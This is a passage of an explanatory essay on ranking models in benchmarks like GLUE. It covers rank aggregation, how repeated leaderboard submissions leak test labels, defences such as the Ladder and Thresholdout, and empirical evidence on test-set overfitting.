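B is now ahead of A, although neither model has changed and C is worse than both overall. This happens with real data too. Rofin and colleagues started with two randomly chosen GLUE systems, added others one at a time and checked whether the order of the first two changed. It changed about eight times per run under the Borda count and never under the average. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranks language models by accuracy, speed and length of output on a history test. Adding Llama-2 there also reversed the order of two other models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5.

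Other ranking rules can't fully avoid such problems. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, and apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three models and two tasks, no rule that uses only the order of the models on each task can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of results:

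- It always produces a consistent overall ranking.
- If every task puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single task decides the overall ranking by itself.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

The Borda count fails the last condition. Majority voting, which decides each pair of models by a majority of tasks, meets it but can fail the first, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting works if the rankings follow certain patterns, as they do on some benchmarks. The theorem doesn't apply to the average, which uses the scores themselves and not just their order.

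Colombo and colleagues removed tasks at random and found that a ranking made by combining models' ranks on each task stayed closer to the original than a ranking by average score did. The average's dependence on the choice of tasks is a weakness that *SuperGLUE* shares. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) recalculated the averages of 55 models on different subsets of SuperGLUE's eight tasks and got inconsistent rankings.

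But ranks also discard the size of each difference, so a lead of one WNLI answer counts as much as a lead of ten points. This makes noise worse at the top of the leaderboard, where scores are close. The seven best systems in Rofin and colleagues' data had GLUE scores between 90.5 and 91.2, so one or two answers on a small task can move a system several places.

Wang and colleagues kept equal weights in SuperGLUE because they lacked a fair criterion for weighting the tasks differently. For GLUE, weighting tasks by their number of test examples would have been worse than equal weighting. It would have reduced the sampling error, but QQP would have made up 92% of the score and RTE less than 1%, so the score would hardly have rewarded the sharing of knowledge that the small tasks were meant to encourage.

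## What the submission limit protects and what it costs

GLUE's organisers keep the labels of four test sets private, but every score they return depends on those labels and so reveals something about them. With enough scores, a team can raise its result on the test sentences without improving its model on others. The limit of two submissions a day slows this down.

### How repeated scores leak the labels

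WNLI is the easiest task to exploit. Suppose a team submits answers for its 146 test examples, then changes one answer and submits again. The score rises or falls by 0.7 points depending on whether the new answer is right, which reveals the label for that example. The team could learn all 146 labels with 147 submissions, which would take about ten weeks at two a day or two years at SuperGLUE's six a month. This wouldn't work on QQP, because one answer changes the accuracy by less than 0.001 points and the leaderboard shows only one decimal place.

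Honest teams can benefit from repeated scores too. Suppose a team trains six equally good versions of a model and submits them all, which takes three days under the submission limit. If the versions make independent errors, the best score will on average be 1.27 standard errors above their true accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the standard error on WNLI is 2.5 points, so the team gains about 3 points on WNLI and 0.35 on the GLUE score. The GLUE gain is larger than RoBERTa's lead over XLNet.

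Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain. If $d$ is the share of examples on which exactly one of two versions is right and $n$ is the number of test examples, the average gain from the best of six is about

$$1.27\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

If two models are each 90% accurate and make errors independently, they disagree on 18% of examples ($d=0.18$). By Card and colleagues' formula, two strong GLUE models with that accuracy disagree on only about 6%, which lowers the expected gain from picking the best of six versions to 1.8 points on WNLI and 0.2 on the GLUE score. If the six versions are identical, there is no gain.

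GLUE's website also returns a score for each task, so a team can combine the WNLI answers from one submission with the CoLA answers from another. If errors are independent, choosing the best of six whole submissions adds about 0.5 points to the GLUE score, while choosing the best of six separately for each task adds about 1.1.

The daily limit does little against this kind of selection, because most of the gain comes from the first few attempts. The best of 60 submissions, a month's worth at two a day, is 2.3 standard errors too high on average, less than twice the gain from six. The limit works much better against methods that combine the information in many scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe one such method, the boosting attack:

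1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each example, choose the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance on these examples, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. On a test set of 3,000 examples with two equally common labels, the best of 1,000 random submissions would score about 53%, but the majority vote would score about 63%. The majority vote would still be right only half the time on new examples. At two submissions a day, the attack would take 500 days.

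### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

In general, if a team picks $k$ models in advance and scores them on $n$ examples, the largest error among the scores scales like $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If the team uses earlier scores to build later models, the error can scale like $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is much larger when $k$ is large.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that a common way of building a classifier can badly overfit a test set. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no model could be right more than half the time on new data. They split the examples evenly into training and test sets, picked features that correlated with the label in the same direction on both, and built a classifier from 500 of them. Its accuracy on the test set was over 63%.

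Their remedy, Thresholdout, returns less information. A program compares the model's training score with its test score. If the two are close, the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree. Otherwise it returns the test score with random noise added. This prevented the overfitting in the experiment. On GLUE, development scores could replace training scores, but on QQP and WNLI the development and test scores often differ just because the two sets have different mixes of labels.

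In the Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competitions, a team sees a new score only if its submission beats its own previous best by some margin. Otherwise it sees the old best again. Accuracy can't rise by a margin $\eta$ more than about $1/\eta$ times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the test set. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, the error in the reported best score grows at most like $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. One version sets the margin at about one standard error of the difference between two submissions. For the GLUE score that is roughly 0.3 points, so a team with 88.4 would have to reach about 88.7 to see a new score.

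The Ladder would have protected GLUE less well than this suggests. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting on small test sets, such as WNLI's. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data the Ladder needs also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

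Reporting a separate score for each task creates another problem. The Ladder seldom has to reveal anything when submissions are ranked by a single average, because few of them set a record, but with several tasks many more submissions can be the best under some weighting of the tasks. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that the amount of test data needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of tasks, up to the amount needed when every score is public.

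They also tried a version of the boosting attack on data from four language-model benchmarks. The attacker built systems that sent each question to one of two existing models at random, then combined the successful systems by majority vote. In some trials, the attacker saw a system's task scores only if no earlier system had matched or beaten it on every task. In 88% to 100% of these trials, the final system ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. When the attacker saw only average scores that set a new record, this happened in 1% to 76% of trials.

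These attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, which would take about 3 to 45 years at two a day, although fewer would often have been enough. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary model development.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

Researchers have reused some test sets far more than GLUE's, with surprisingly little harm. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) made new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

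The better models, most of them newer, lost less accuracy on the new images. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the order of the models hardly changed. If developers had fitted their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

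*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) covers 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, whose scores competitors see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winners. In the 34 competitions that used accuracy, the average gap between the two scores was usually under two points, and either score was higher about equally often. Five competitions had larger gaps, but their test sets were very small or split into parts that weren't comparable. Roelofs and colleagues questioned whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable.

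That doubt is harder to apply to GLUE. Kaggle also limits submissions, so its competitions aren't evidence of what happens without a limit. Kaggle competitors also know that the private part of the test set decides the prize, so they have little reason to chase lucky scores on the public part. GLUE has no such private part, so a lucky score counts in full. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting, and seven of GLUE's nine tasks have fewer.

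Kaggle has exceptions as well. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on particle-physics data in which the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. The team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle competitions, ranks the agents against the private leaderboards because some submissions had overfitted to the public ones.

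The effects are generally small partly because models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. By the standard calculation, ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough to measure the accuracy of about 257,000 models, with 95% confidence that every measurement is within one percentage point. Allowing for similarity raises the number of models about fourfold. Both figures assume that researchers choose the models in advance. WNLI's test set is too small to measure even one model that precisely.

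*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites earlier work showing that reusing a test set does less harm when there are many classes. Most GLUE tasks have two classes, compared with 1,000 in ImageNet.

The organisers of MS MARCO, Microsoft's benchmark for ranking search results, checked their leaderboard for overfitting. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) report in *MS MARCO* that each group could submit two runs a month and that every submission was public. Each run also covered 45 queries that didn't count towards the public score. On these queries, the leaderboard's top run ranked third or fourth on average by MS MARCO's own labels and fifth or sixth by more thorough ones. The institution behind it had made only two submissions, while the most active institution had made 12.

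So the top run probably didn't win through repeated attempts, although 45 queries are too few to rule out mild overfitting. Craswell and colleagues also warn that groups can overfit together by sharing code and copying whatever has scored well, which a limit on each group doesn't prevent.

Private scoring is risky when users can choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes between pairs of answers, let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, enough to raise a model's expected win rate from 50% to about 57%. GLUE users can also keep their weaker results private, but the Arena figure doesn't apply directly to GLUE. Some of the gain from testing several versions may also be real, because one version may be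 better than the others.

Some competitors submit many times when they can. In the development phase of a 2023 contest on judging translations and summaries, one participant made 417 of the 1,048 submissions (Leiter, Opitz and colleagues, 2023, *The Eval4NLP 2023 Shared Task on Prompting Large Language Models*). The organisers limited submissions to ten a day in the test phase to stop participants from fitting their methods to the test set.

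### What is known about GLUE

No study seems to have collected a second hidden test set for GLUE, so nobody has directly measured how much its leaderboard entries overfitted. The closest evidence is an experiment on three of its tasks with public data. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, pooled each task's training and development examples and split them into new sets 30 times. On each split, they fine-tuned eight pre-trained models with 30 random combinations of settings. They compared choosing the best combination on the test examples with choosing it on separate development examples.

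| Task | Gain in test accuracy from choosing on the test examples | Models that overtook a rival when only they had this advantage | Changes in the ranking when all eight had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 1.3 to 2.8 points | 5 of 8 | none |
| MRPC | 1.0 to 1.6 points | 5 of 8 | one neighbouring pair swapped |
| CoLA | 0.2 to 0.9 points | 4 of 8 | one neighbouring pair swapped |

Overfitting does little harm to a ranking when it affects all models about equally, but much more when one team has had 30 tries and its rivals have had one. On GLUE, 30 tries would take 15 days. The gain on the real RTE test set should be smaller than in this experiment, since the test set's 3,000 examples outnumber the experiment's whole pool. Random search doesn't use earlier results to choose the next settings, so methods that do could produce larger gains.

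The main gains in GLUE's history are much too large for repeated submissions to explain. BERT's 7.7-point lead over GPT, for example, came from a single submission. But the seven best systems in Rofin and colleagues' data scored within 0.7 points of each other. If seven equally good systems disagreed on 6% of examples, chance alone would spread their scores over about 0.6 points. Even a limit of one submission per team would not have removed this uncertainty about the order of the top systems.

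### What the limit costs

The largest cost is probably that the limit helped push researchers towards the development sets, which anyone can use as often as they like. Some of these are much smaller than the test sets. On RTE, at 90% accuracy with independent errors, picking the best of six models overstates the result by 2.3 points on the 277 development examples and by 0.7 on the 3,000 test examples. So a rule meant to prevent overfitting encouraged researchers to use data on which it is worse. (On CoLA and STS-B the two sets are about the same size, so the move makes little difference there.)

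Developers can also train models on public test data. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that variants of the older models BART and T5 reached strong leaderboard scores after being trained on the public test data of the HELM Lite benchmark, but did not generalise well. GLUE's development labels are just as easy to train on.

Researchers lose medians over seeds, test-set ablations and some error analysis, though the loss of error analysis is due more to the hidden labels than to the submission limit. The website returns only aggregate scores, so researchers can't see which test sentences their model got wrong. They also can't run McNemar's test against a rival entry without that entry's predictions and the labels.

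The limit also affects teams unequally. It restricts submissions but not the training runs behind them, and Phang and colleagues had 100 runs to choose from on each small task. A group with one graphics card has the same two submissions a day but much weaker candidates to choose from. Large groups may also have more accounts, and organisers of other contests have suspected competitors of registering duplicates.

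### Other designs

GLUE's organisers could have protected the test sets in other ways.

| Design | What it would fix | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Several seeds in one submission | scores that depend on a single run | ablations still need many submissions |
| Delayed scores | tuning after every result | slower research |
| Rounded scores, or the Ladder | rankings based on tiny differences | small real gains disappear too |
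| A second hidden set | undetected overfitting to the first | less test data for each score |
| Fresh test data every year | reuse over many years | cost, and scores that are hard to compare |

The simplest change would have been to let a team upload predictions from several seeds, say five, and get back only the median score for each task. The website would return as many numbers as it does now, so five runs should leak about as much information about the test set as one. This would have addressed Clark and colleagues' reason for preferring development results.

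If the website released scores once a month, a team couldn't adjust its model after every submission. But the boosting attack needs only one round of feedback, so a delay would work against it only if submissions were also limited. Rounding the scores would be an even weaker defense, because Blum and Hardt show that the attack works whenever scores are accurate to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For WNLI that is 8 points, and coarser rounding would make the scores nearly useless for comparing models.

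The organisers could have used a second hidden test set to check whether the leaders kept their advantage. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows how public and private scores developed in several competitions, including those where the two differed most. QQP and MNLI have enough test examples to split, but halving WNLI would leave 73 examples in each part and raise the standard error at 90% accuracy from 2.5 to 3.5 points. Kaggle can reveal its private scores when a contest ends, but GLUE's leaderboard has no closing date. Its organisers would have had to publish the second scores rarely or, like MS MARCO's organisers, use them only to watch for overfitting.

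Fresh test data gives the strongest protection. TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, collects new queries every year and takes one round of submissions, which Craswell and colleagues call the "gold standard" for avoiding reuse. If GLUE had done the same, its organisers could have published each year's old labels for error analysis. But someone would have had to write new pronoun puzzles and get more labels from Quora. Scores from different years would also be hard to compare, since even Recht and colleagues' careful copy of ImageNet's test set was harder than the original. To make them comparable, the organisers would have needed to run the old models on the new sentences, but GLUE collects only predictions.
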